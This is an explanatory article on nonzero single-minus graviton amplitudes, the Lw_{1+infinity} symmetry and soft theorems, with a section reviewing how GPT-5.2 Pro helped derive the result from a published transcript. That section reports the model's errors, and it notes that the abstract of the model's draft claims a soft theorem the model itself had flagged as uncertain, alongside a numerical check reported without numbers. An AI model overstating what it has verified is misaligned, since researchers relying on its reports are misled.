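A small area-preserving displacement of a plane with coordinates q and p comes from a function h(q, p). It moves each point by an amount proportional to (∂h/∂p, −∂h/∂q), as in Hamiltonian mechanics. If we make two such displacements in opposite orders, the results differ by a displacement that comes from the Poisson bracket of the two functions. With this bracket, the functions on the plane form the algebra w_{1+∞}. *Celestial holography* (2023) calls the algebra's appearance in gravity "very natural" because of this link to Penrose's construction.

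The gluing can differ for each direction z of the spinor λ, so it needs a function of q and p for every z. Such families of functions form the larger algebra Lw_{1+∞}. The L stands for "loop" because z can run around a closed loop, which is unrelated to the loops in Feynman diagrams.

The connection with gravitons is easiest to see if we build the functions from plane waves. For an arrow λ̃ with components λ̃¹ and λ̃², let

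E(λ̃) = exp(i q λ̃¹ + i p λ̃²).

Differentiating gives

{E(λ̃₁), E(λ̃₂)} = [12] E(λ̃₁ + λ̃₂).

Two arrows combine into their sum, multiplied by their square bracket. Two gravitons with the same z merge in the same way. Miller identifies each element of Lw_{1+∞} with a plus graviton, and the symmetry acts on a spacetime by adding one more graviton.

### Were the amplitudes missing?

Physicists often say that tree amplitudes are classical solutions in another form. Penrose's solutions of self-dual gravity are highly non-trivial, yet the theory's tree amplitudes seemed to vanish for more than three particles. The graviton paper calls this a "conundrum". A year earlier, Guevara, Himwich and Miller (2025) remarked in a footnote to *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an Lw_{1+∞} Ward Identity* that one would expect Lw_{1+∞} to generate the self-dual amplitudes, although these vanish at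 tree level. The graviton paper answers that the amplitudes are nonzero for any number of gravitons.

Miller's notes suggest that the puzzle had a simpler answer. To find a classical solution, we can start with a sum of weak plane waves, substitute it into the field equation, and add corrections order by order. For two waves φ₁ and φ₂, keeping only terms in which each wave appears at most once, the result is

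φ = φ₁ + φ₂ − (κ/2) ([12]/⟨12⟩) φ₁φ₂.

The coefficient of the last term is, up to polarization factors, the two-graviton current J(1, 2). Likewise, at every order, the corrections to a classical solution are the Berends–Giele currents with one leg off shell, and the sum over Cayley trees gives all of them explicitly. For generic momenta, the currents therefore already contain the nonlinear structure of the solutions.

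An amplitude contains much less, because only terms in the current that behave like 1/p_n² survive when leg n goes on shell. The correction above has total momentum p₁ + p₂, whose square ⟨12⟩[12] is nonzero for generic momenta, so it is not a free wave that can travel to infinity. If the waves are packets with well-separated values of z, the correction is significant only where the packets overlap. A solution can be complicated there and still have zero amplitude. Miller connects the vanishing amplitudes with integrability, the same property that makes the equations solvable.

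The currents contain everything in a classical solution, while the amplitudes keep only the on-shell part. The puzzle depended on assuming that the amplitudes contain everything, so it did not require them to be nonzero.

Even so, the new amplitudes add something to this picture. If we keep the iε, the correction for two waves also contains

(iκ/4) |[12]| δ(⟨12⟩) φ₁φ₂.

When ⟨12⟩ = 0, the total momentum is on shell, and this term is a free wave with the arrow λ̃₁ + λ̃₂. Its coefficient contains |[12]|, the three-graviton amplitude. Single-minus amplitudes with more gravitons likewise describe on-shell waves that the calculation for generic momenta leaves out. Guevara and colleagues have not reconstructed a curved spacetime from these amplitudes alone. Doing so would be the most direct evidence that the amplitudes encode Penrose's solutions.

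The currents also show how the symmetry generates solutions. To add a graviton s to a solution, we let it merge with each existing graviton i in turn, with the factor [si]/⟨si⟩. For two gravitons the sum over Cayley trees is T₁₂ = [12]/⟨12⟩. Adding graviton 3 gives

T₁₂₃ = ([31]/⟨31⟩) · [1+3,2]/⟨12⟩ + ([32]/⟨32⟩) · [1,2+3]/⟨12⟩.

Expanding the brackets gives four terms. Two are the trees 3–1–2 and 1–2–3. The other two contain [31][32] and combine into the remaining tree, 1–3–2, because 1/⟨31⟩ − 1/⟨32⟩ = ⟨12⟩/(⟨31⟩⟨32⟩). Repeating the step gives the sum over Cayley trees for any number of gravitons. Miller calls this rule the Lw_{1+∞} Ward identity.

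### A tower of soft theorems

Lw_{1+∞} also appears in the scattering amplitudes of general relativity, even though the theory has many solutions that are not self-dual. Physicists found it there by studying gravitons of very low energy. *w_{1+∞} and the Celestial Sphere* (Strominger, 2021) explains that a soft theorem is a linear relation between amplitudes that holds when the energy of one particle goes to zero, and that any such theorem can be rewritten as a symmetry with a conservation law. Weinberg's soft theorem, for example, corresponds to "supertranslations", which include the ordinary translations of space and time. Further soft theorems hold at higher orders in the energy.

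The plane waves show how these orders fit into one algebra. For a graviton with λ̃ = ω(1, z̃),

E(λ̃) = exp(iω(q + z̃p)) = 1 + iω(q + z̃p) − ½ω²(q + z̃p)² + …

Each power of the energy comes with a polynomial of the same degree in q and p. The linear polynomials correspond to Weinberg's soft theorem, the quadratic ones to the subleading soft theorem, and the cubic ones to the sub-subleading soft theorem. The bracket of the constant polynomial with any other polynomial is zero.

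In March 2021, Guevara, Himwich and colleagues derived the algebra of the whole tower in *Holographic Symmetry Algebras for Gauge Theory and Gravity*, but in a form full of factorials. Two months later, Strominger rescaled the algebra's elements and found the much simpler relations of w_{1+∞}. Both derivations are at tree level and use only plus-helicity soft particles. If two soft particles have opposite helicities, the result can depend on which particle's energy is taken to zero first.

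The first three soft theorems generate all the others in the infinite tower. This is because the bracket of polynomials of degrees a and b has degree a + b − 2. Linear and quadratic polynomials therefore never produce anything of higher degree, but cubic ones do. For example, {q³, p³} = 9q²p² has degree four, and its bracket with another cubic has degree five. In the March 2021 paper, Guevara and colleagues conclude that the higher symmetries put no new constraints on scattering.

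Loop corrections change the soft theorems of general relativity. For self-dual gravity, the literature describes the effect of loops in two ways, which are compatible because they concern different properties. In the 2025 MHV paper, Guevara and colleagues call the symmetry "perturbatively exact". According to Miller, the one-loop amplitudes still behave as expected when one ⟨ij⟩ goes to zero, which is where Lw_{1+∞} appears. *Two-Loop n-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* attributes the one-loop amplitudes to an anomaly, a quantum effect that breaks a classical conservation law. This anomaly affects the conserved currents that make the classical theory solvable.

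### Generating the MHV amplitudes

At each order, the soft theorems apply derivatives with respect to λ̃_i to the smaller amplitude. Over all orders, these derivatives form the series for exp(λ̃_s · ∂/∂λ̃_i), which by Taylor's theorem replaces λ̃_i with λ̃_i + λ̃_s. The universal part of the soft expansion is therefore the same sum over mergers that builds the currents.

An amplitude can also contain terms that this universal part misses. In the MHV paper, Guevara, Himwich and Miller proved that Hodges' formula has none. Let Hₙ be his expression for the MHV amplitude without the δ-functions for momentum conservation. In the frame λ_i = (1, z_i), it obeys

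Hₙ = Σ over i ≠ s of ([si]/⟨si⟩) · Hₙ₋₁(λ̃_i → λ̃_i + λ̃_s),

where s is the plus graviton being added and i runs over all the others, including the two minus gravitons. If those are 1 and 2, the recursion starts from

H₃ = ⟨12⟩⁶ / (⟨23⟩²⟨31⟩²).

H₃ does not depend on any arrow, so for four gravitons the rule multiplies it by [41]/⟨41⟩ + [42]/⟨42⟩ + [43]/⟨43⟩. Larger amplitudes follow by adding one graviton at a time. The proof uses the expansion of Hodges' determinant as a sum over forests, each made of three trees that contain gravitons 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Adding a graviton produces several terms for the same forest, and a longer version of the identity used for T₁₂₃ combines them.

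Unlike BCFW recursion, this recursion does not conserve total momentum when it replaces λ̃_i with λ̃_i + λ̃_s, because two massless momenta with different values of z do not add up to a massless momentum. Guevara, Himwich and Miller therefore apply the recursion without the momentum δ-functions and multiply by them at the end. They can generate the two δ-functions for Σλ̃_i naturally from the symmetry, but not the two for Σz_iλ̃_i.

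Half-collinear momenta avoid this difficulty because any two of them add up to a massless momentum and Σλ̃_i = 0 is enough to conserve total momentum.

### The identity for single-minus amplitudes

In the graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues assume that the same identity holds for single-minus amplitudes. Restoring the iε turns [si]/⟨si⟩ into [si]²/(p_si² + iε), where p_si = p_s + p_i. Its δ-function term is −(i/2)|[si]|δ(⟨si⟩). The general form of the amplitude already accounts for the δ-function and the factor of −i, which leaves

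M₁…ₙ = ½ Σ over i ≠ s of |[si]| · M₍without s₎(λ̃_i → λ̃_i + λ̃_s).

We can test this on the four-graviton decay with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2), taking graviton 1 as s. The smaller amplitude is the three-graviton amplitude |[23]|, with the indicated arrow changed.

| Graviton 1 merges with | Size of the bracket | Smaller amplitude | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | \|[1+2,3]\| = 9 | 9 |
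| 3 | 5 | \|[2,1+3]\| = 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | \|[23]\| = 4 | 24 |

The products add up to 48, and half of that is 24, the correct amplitude. The products are also the sizes of the residues of the three Feynman diagrams. With the signs of the brackets included, they add up to zero, so the principal-value terms cancel here too.

The identity holds for all half-collinear momenta of four gravitons. Momentum conservation gives |[1+2,3]| = |[34]| and |[2,1+3]| = |[24]|, so the three products are always |[12][34]|, |[13][24]| and |[14][23]|. Testing the assumption therefore requires at least five gravitons.

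### A sum that telescopes

The gravitons are numbered so that z̃₁ < … < z̃_{n−2} < z̃_n < z̃_{n−1}. Guevara and colleagues show by induction that, in the decay region, the product S₁S₂ ⋯ S_{n−2} satisfies the identity for any number of gravitons. They assume the product formula for n − 1 gravitons, add graviton s, and check that the formula holds for n gravitons.

Consider first the mergers with outgoing gravitons above s. Let R_i be the sum of |[sb]| over the outgoing gravitons b above i, so that |[si]| = R_{i−1} − R_i. Now define

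Q_i = R_i · ∏(S_a for a < s) · ∏(S_a − |[sa]| for s < a ≤ i) · ∏(S_a for a > i),

where a never exceeds n − 2. Merging s with i contributes exactly Q_{i−1} − Q_i. When we add these contributions, every intermediate Q cancels and only Q_s remains. Since R_s = S_s, this is the full product.

The mergers with leg n and with the gravitons below s also telescope, and their sum is again the full product. The total is twice the amplitude, and the factor of one half removes the doubling. The two groups have brackets of opposite sign, so the principal-value terms cancel for any n.

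The five-graviton decay with ω = (1, 1, 1, 1, −4) and z̃ = (0, 2, 3, 11, 4) has soft factors 16, 10 and 8 and amplitude 1280. For s = 1 the Q's are

- Q₁ = 16 · 10 · 8 = 1280,
- Q₂ = 14 · 8 · 8 = 896,
- Q₃ = 11 · 8 · 5 = 440,
- Q₄ = 0.

Merging graviton 1 with gravitons 2, 3 and 4 therefore contributes 384, 456 and 440, which add up to 1280. There are no gravitons below graviton 1, and merging it with graviton 5 contributes 16 · 80 = 1280. The total is 2560, and half of that is 1280, as expected.

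### Why the walls matter

In this example, merging graviton 1 with graviton 3 gives a graviton with ω = 2 and z̃ = 1.5, which lies below graviton 2 instead of above it, so the shift has crossed a wall. The four-graviton amplitude for these momenta is 180, so the merger should contribute 3 · 180 = 540. The proof instead uses the polynomial from the original side of the wall, which gives 152 and hence the contribution of 456. With 540, the identity would give 1322 instead of 1280.

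Guevara and colleagues avoid this by first giving graviton s very little energy, so that no merger changes the order of the gravitons. They then assume that the amplitude is analytic throughout the chamber. Since both sides are polynomials there, the result also holds when graviton s has more energy. Their derivation from symmetry thus rests on two assumptions:

- the identity for MHV amplitudes carries over to single-minus amplitudes;
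- the chamber contains no hidden walls.

The symmetry alone does not justify the identity, which also requires the universal part of the soft expansion to be the whole stripped amplitude. The algebra is not special to gravity either. Miller notes that recent work has found it in every four-dimensional conformal field theory (a type of quantum theory with no preferred length scale). But the identity was worth trying because the currents of self-dual gravity already obey it for generic momenta.

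The tree formula resolves both points in the decay region. It follows from the Berends–Giele recursion, which does not use Lw_{1+∞}, and it gives the same product and shows that each chamber contains no walls. The telescoping calculation then proves that the single-minus amplitudes satisfy the identity in this region. The assumptions behind the symmetry argument are therefore correct for these momenta.

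### Outside the decay region

In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues say they do not know whether the symmetry can also determine the amplitudes outside the decay region. The identity itself can hold there. One example has four outgoing gravitons with ω = 1 and z̃ = (0, 4, 7, 13), and an ingoing graviton with z̃₅ = 6, so two outgoing gravitons lie on each side of it. The sum over trees gives M = 2340. This is not a product of soft factors, because it is divisible by 13 and none of the five soft factors is.

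Now use the identity to add graviton 3. None of the mergers crosses a wall.

| Graviton 3 merges with | Size of the bracket | Smaller amplitude | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 180 | 1260 |
| 2 | 3 | 360 | 1080 |
| 4 | 6 | 288 | 1728 |
| 5 | 4 | 153 | 612 |

Half the sum of the products is again 2340. The identity therefore does not depend on the amplitude being a product of soft factors.

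One example cannot show that the symmetry fixes every single-minus amplitude. The method starts with a graviton of very low energy and stays within one chamber, so it cannot start in any chamber where no graviton can lose its energy without crossing a wall. There, one would also need to know how the amplitude changes at the wall, where the symmetry produces extra δ-function terms that Guevara and colleagues ignore.

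## How GPT-5.2 Pro was used to go from gluons to gravitons

The graviton paper extends the gluon paper, which the same five authors released less than three weeks earlier, in February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, contributed to both. Two of the authors, Lupsasca and Weil, work for OpenAI. The company has published a long transcript of the model's work on gravitons. The transcript contains the main result and several mistakes that the model or its user later corrected.

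### The gluon formula

Strominger, Skinner and Guevara suspected that single-minus gluon tree amplitudes could be nonzero before AI gave them any useful help. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for these amplitudes, which the three could not simplify. They gave it to ChatGPT in spring 2025, but Strominger said it "just fumbled". In January 2026, Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of Lupsasca, his former student.

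By then the authors had results by hand for up to six gluons. The five-gluon amplitude was a sum of eight terms, each a product of three signs, and the six-gluon amplitude had 32 terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) credits GPT-5.2 Pro with reducing these sums to short products when one gluon decays into the others. For five gluons, with the minus gluon as leg 5, the product is

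A₁₂₃₄₅ = ⅛ (sg[12] + sg[51]) (sg[23] + sg[5,1+2]) (sg[34] + sg[45]).

By momentum conservation, [45] equals [5,1+2+3]. Each factor therefore combines the sign for two neighbouring gluons with the sign for leg 5 and all the gluons up to that point. The model extended this pattern to any number of gluons:

A₁…ₙ = 2²⁻ⁿ ∏ ( sg[m,m+1] + sg[n,1+2+…+m] ),  m = 1, …, n − 2.

This is formula (39) of the gluon paper, which labels the minus gluon 1 instead of n. The amplitude is piecewise constant, with values −1, 0 or 1, and can change only where one of the brackets changes sign.

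The formula was still a guess based on four cases. An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. Guevara and colleagues describe this model as new, while OpenAI calls it a "scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2", which suggests it was an existing model run inside software that organizes its work.

The authors spent another week checking the calculation by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula solves the Berends–Giele recursion, has the right soft limit, and obeys the identities that relate different cyclic orders of the gluons. One of these identities requires the amplitudes for the three orders of four gluons to add up to zero. In the earlier four-particle decay example, they are 1, 0 and −1.

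The Harvard Gazette writes that the internal model solved the problem "in its entirety". This is fair if the problem was to find and prove a short formula. But people had chosen the problem, suspected that the amplitudes were nonzero, and calculated the cases from which GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the pattern.

### What changes for gravity

Both theories build each current recursively from two smaller ones, labelled by sets A and B. For gluons, A and B must be neighbouring stretches of an ordered list, and each step contributes one factor of [A,B]. For gravitons, A and B can be any two sets, and the factor is [A,B]². The other differences follow from these two.

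For neighbouring gluons u and v, the δ-function term of a line carries the factor sg[uv]. For gravitons, the numerator has an extra factor of [uv], which turns the sign into an absolute value because [uv] sg[uv] = |[uv]|.

Without a fixed order, there are also many more ways to connect and group the particles. The product of angle brackets in the Parke–Taylor formula corresponds to a single chain joining each gluon to the next. For gravitons, a sum over all Cayley trees replaces this product. The table gives the numbers for seven particles.

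| | Gluons in a fixed order | Gravitons |
|---|---|---|
| Trees joining the six plus particles | 1 chain | 1,296 Cayley trees |
| Ways to divide them into clusters | 32 ordered lists | 203 set partitions |
| Factor for each line of a tree | sg[uv] | \|[uv]\| |
| Stripped amplitude inside a chamber | An integer constant | A polynomial of degree 5 |
| Where the product formula holds | Every decay of one particle | Decays with one outlier |

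These changes are systematic enough that someone who knew the gluon derivation could expect a similar one to work for gravity. The outlier condition in the last row was harder to foresee, because the gluon formula doesn't need one.

### Twelve prompts

OpenAI (2026) published the transcript as a 110-page printout of a ChatGPT session. The first quarter is mostly the source code of the gluon paper, which the user pasted into the first prompt. The user wrote twelve prompts and, after the tenth, added three clarifications before the model produced its draft. The stated thinking times total about five and a half hours.

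| | What the user asked for | Minutes | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the gluon paper closely | 31 | A summary of its two appendices |
| 2 | Generalize it to gravity | 19 | A guess: a sum over all trees |
| 3 | "go ahead" | 31 | The same guess, now with a derivation |
| 4 | Treat general half-collinear momenta first | 35 | The vertices V and V̄ and a recursion |
| 5 | Verify the combination V − V̄ | 27 | A derivation for each tree |
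| 6 | Work out four and five gravitons | 35 | Explicit formulas and soft limits |
| 7 | Take the "next natural step" | 30 | The tree sum for decays |
| 8 | Simplify it with the matrix-tree theorem | 27 | An explanation of why this fails |
| 9 | Look for extra conditions that help | 20 | The outlier condition and the product |
| 10 | Turn the gluon paper into a graviton paper | 37 | A full draft |
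| 11 | Shorten it and add a five-graviton example | 18 | A second draft |
| 12 | Write a section on MHV amplitudes | 20 | That section |

The second prompt contained the most important physical input. The user supplied the gravity recursion with its squared bracket, asked for full permutation symmetry, and gave the soft theorem as a test. The user also told the model, "You are a brilliant theoretical physicist," and said that the manipulations were "the same" as for gluons.

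The session is titled "GR singmin - regenerate", possibly because the tenth prompt asks the model to "regenerate" the paper with gravitons. A line on page 54 marks the chat as "Branched from Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH", which ChatGPT adds when a user copies a chat up to some point and continues it separately. The first four replies therefore seem to come from an earlier chat, which was itself probably a branch of another. The recursion in the second prompt has a leftover label, 68.6, so the user had probably copied it from a longer document or chat.

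OpenAI calls the transcript the "initial exchange" in its March announcement. It is more likely one path through several related chats, and we can't tell from it how many other attempts there were or how they went.

### The wrong formula

The model first proposed adding up all Cayley trees on all n gravitons, with a factor of |[ij]| for each line. The matrix-tree theorem, which first appears here on page 38, turns this sum into a determinant. The model wrote that the formula was something to aim for and that it had no proof.

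The formula is wrong because a tree on n points has n − 1 lines, while the stripped amplitude must scale like a product of n − 2 brackets. For three gravitons, it gives 3[12]² instead of |[12]|. For the four-graviton decay with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2), it gives 1,278 instead of 24.

The formula still passed the user's test. If graviton 1 has very little energy, the largest terms come from trees in which it is at the end of a branch. These terms add up to the sum of the |[1i]| times the formula for the remaining gravitons, as the user had required. A soft theorem relates an amplitude to a smaller one, so it can't rule out a formula that is wrong in a consistent way for every number of gravitons. Comparing this formula with the known three-graviton amplitude would have ruled it out immediately.

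In its next reply, the model gave the same formula as its result. It had replaced every line's factor with its δ-function term and dropped the principal values, which is not allowed when several propagators become infinite together. It then offered to continue with decays, but the user told it to calculate outside the decay region first, so it returned to the general problem.

This was probably the most useful correction in the session. In the next reply the model introduced the vertices V and V̄, the preamplitudes and the general recursion, all of which are in the published paper. It also mistakenly divided all n gravitons into clusters, instead of only the n − 1 plus gravitons. All n arrows add up to zero, so this would make every [A,B] in the sign tests zero. Two replies later the model used the correct set without mentioning the change.

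The model's check of V − V̄ also has a weak step. The identity for products of propagators contains a δ-function that sets p_n² to zero. The model dropped this δ-function as redundant, comparing it to an overall constant δ(0), which is infinite. The δ-function is already among those for momentum conservation, so the calculation can be repaired and the result is correct.

When the model tested the soft limit for four gravitons, it found a factor of one half that was missing from the user's version of the theorem. It suggested removing the one half by multiplying every stripped amplitude by two. That doesn't work, because the two cancels from both sides of the equation. Removing the one half would require a factor that doubles with each added graviton. The user later accepted the one half and told the model to put it in the paper. For five gravitons, the model reported a successful numerical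 check but gave no numbers.

### From a sum over trees to a product

For decays, the model proved that V vanishes. Guevara and colleagues had used a "weighted-variance identity" in the corresponding proof for gluons but had not written the identity out. The model stated and proved a version for arbitrary trees, which left the sum over trees whose lines are all +. It then withdrew its original formula for general decays and suggested that a sum over all trees might still hold in some special region.

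No such region exists for four or more gravitons. An outgoing graviton that is neither the lowest nor the highest in z̃ can sit at the end of a branch, with a single line joining it to either a higher or a lower graviton. The line to a higher graviton is + only if the outgoing graviton lies below z̃_n, and the line to a lower one is + only if it lies above z̃_n. The two kinds of tree therefore can't both survive in the same region.

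The user then asked the model to simplify the sum with the matrix-tree theorem. According to the model's reply, this was impossible in general because the weight of a line depends on the rest of the tree, but a determinant might reappear under special conditions. The user asked whether any extra conditions would help, "for instance a particular ordering" of the z̃'s.

After 20 minutes, the model found the outlier condition, which leaves only the increasing trees. It then used the directed matrix-tree theorem (page 83) to get the product formula.

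OpenAI describes this theorem as a "beautiful and surprising technique". Physicists had already used the ordinary version for MHV graviton amplitudes, so a specialist might have tried it here too. The outlier condition was the more important discovery, because the product can also be derived from the increasing trees without a determinant. The user suggested looking for a condition of this kind, and the model found the right one and proved that it works.

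### The draft and the published paper

The user asked for a draft that would "mimik the gluon paper as close as possible", with uncertain steps in red. The model marked the subleading soft theorem in red, which gives the next term in the expansion for a low-energy graviton. Yet the abstract of its second draft lists this theorem among the properties the amplitudes obey.

The draft also has the wrong prefactor. The model squared the gluon prefactor, perhaps because a graviton's polarization is the product of two gluon polarizations. But the collinear δ-functions appear only once in each theory, so squaring gives the wrong powers. For each plus graviton, the draft has ⟨ra⟩² in the denominator instead of ⟨ra⟩³. The mistake doesn't affect the stripped amplitude, because every ⟨ri⟩ equals one in the frame the model used.

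Guevara and colleagues released the graviton paper on 4 March 2026 and revised it on 9 March. The revised version has the same title, general recursion and three-step proof for decays as the draft. It also shares most of the draft's notation, and some sentences are nearly identical. The draft's section on MHV amplitudes, written in response to the last prompt, has a counterpart in an appendix.

The paper also contains several things that are not in the transcript:

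- the derivation of the decay formula from Lw_{1+∞} symmetry;
- the observation that each factor in the product is a soft factor;
- the four-graviton amplitude as half the sum of three products;
- the general formula without recursion;
- the correct prefactor.

The paper presents the symmetry argument before the recursion, but the work happened in the opposite order. OpenAI confirms that the authors found the connection with the symmetry after "further interaction" with GPT-5.2 Pro. The formula in red was a step toward this connection. It contains the derivative of the smaller amplitude along λ̃_s, which is the first correction from expanding the shift λ̃_i → λ̃_i + λ̃_s in the symmetry identity.

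### Who did what

In its March announcement, written by Lupsasca, a participant in the work, OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem and wrote "an excellent preliminary draft". The transcript supports the claim that the model solved the problem for the decay formula and the general recursion, if "solved" includes the user's help. The user provided the starting equation, redirected the model when it was pursuing a wrong formula, and proposed the kind of simplification to look for. But in several prompts the user did little more than accept the model's suggestion for the next step, and the model did nearly all of the algebra.

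Guevara and colleagues write in the paper that GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal OpenAI model played a significant role "at all stages" of the project. The March announcement does not mention the internal model, and every page of the transcript that identifies a model names GPT-5.2 Pro. The internal model supplied the proof for gluons, but its part in the graviton work is much less clear.

OpenAI also reports that most of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing, rather than finding the formulas. It gives no breakdown in hours. The mistakes in the transcript make the claim plausible, since someone had to catch the wrong prefactor and decide whether the subleading soft theorem was right.

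The authors verified the final graviton formulas analytically and checked them against known limits. For decays with one outlier, they also had two derivations of the same product, one from the recursion and one from the symmetry. The symmetry derivation relies on assumptions that only the recursion derivation justifies, but it would probably have exposed a mistake in the product.

### Outside views and publication

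Most published reactions from physicists outside the project concern the gluon paper. OpenAI included two in its February announcement. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study wrote that he had been curious about these degenerate scattering processes for about fifteen years. He has long thought that computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and he considers this example "especially well-suited" to modern AI. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "journal-level research" and a template for how experts can validate results from language models.

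OpenAI chose to publish both statements, and Guevara and colleagues thank Arkani-Hamed for discussions, so neither is a fully independent review. Krys, who pointed out that the special momenta don't exist in ordinary spacetime, was also writing about gluons, and none of the three assessed the graviton transcript.

Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that the gluon formula was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". Strominger said that without the AI, the physicists might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found one.

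Brandhuber and colleagues later built on the result in a paper on supersymmetry and dual conformal symmetry. They did most of the calculations with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

Both the gluon and the graviton paper were preprints when OpenAI announced them. In February OpenAI said the gluon paper was being submitted to a journal, but it didn't mention a journal when it announced the graviton paper in March.
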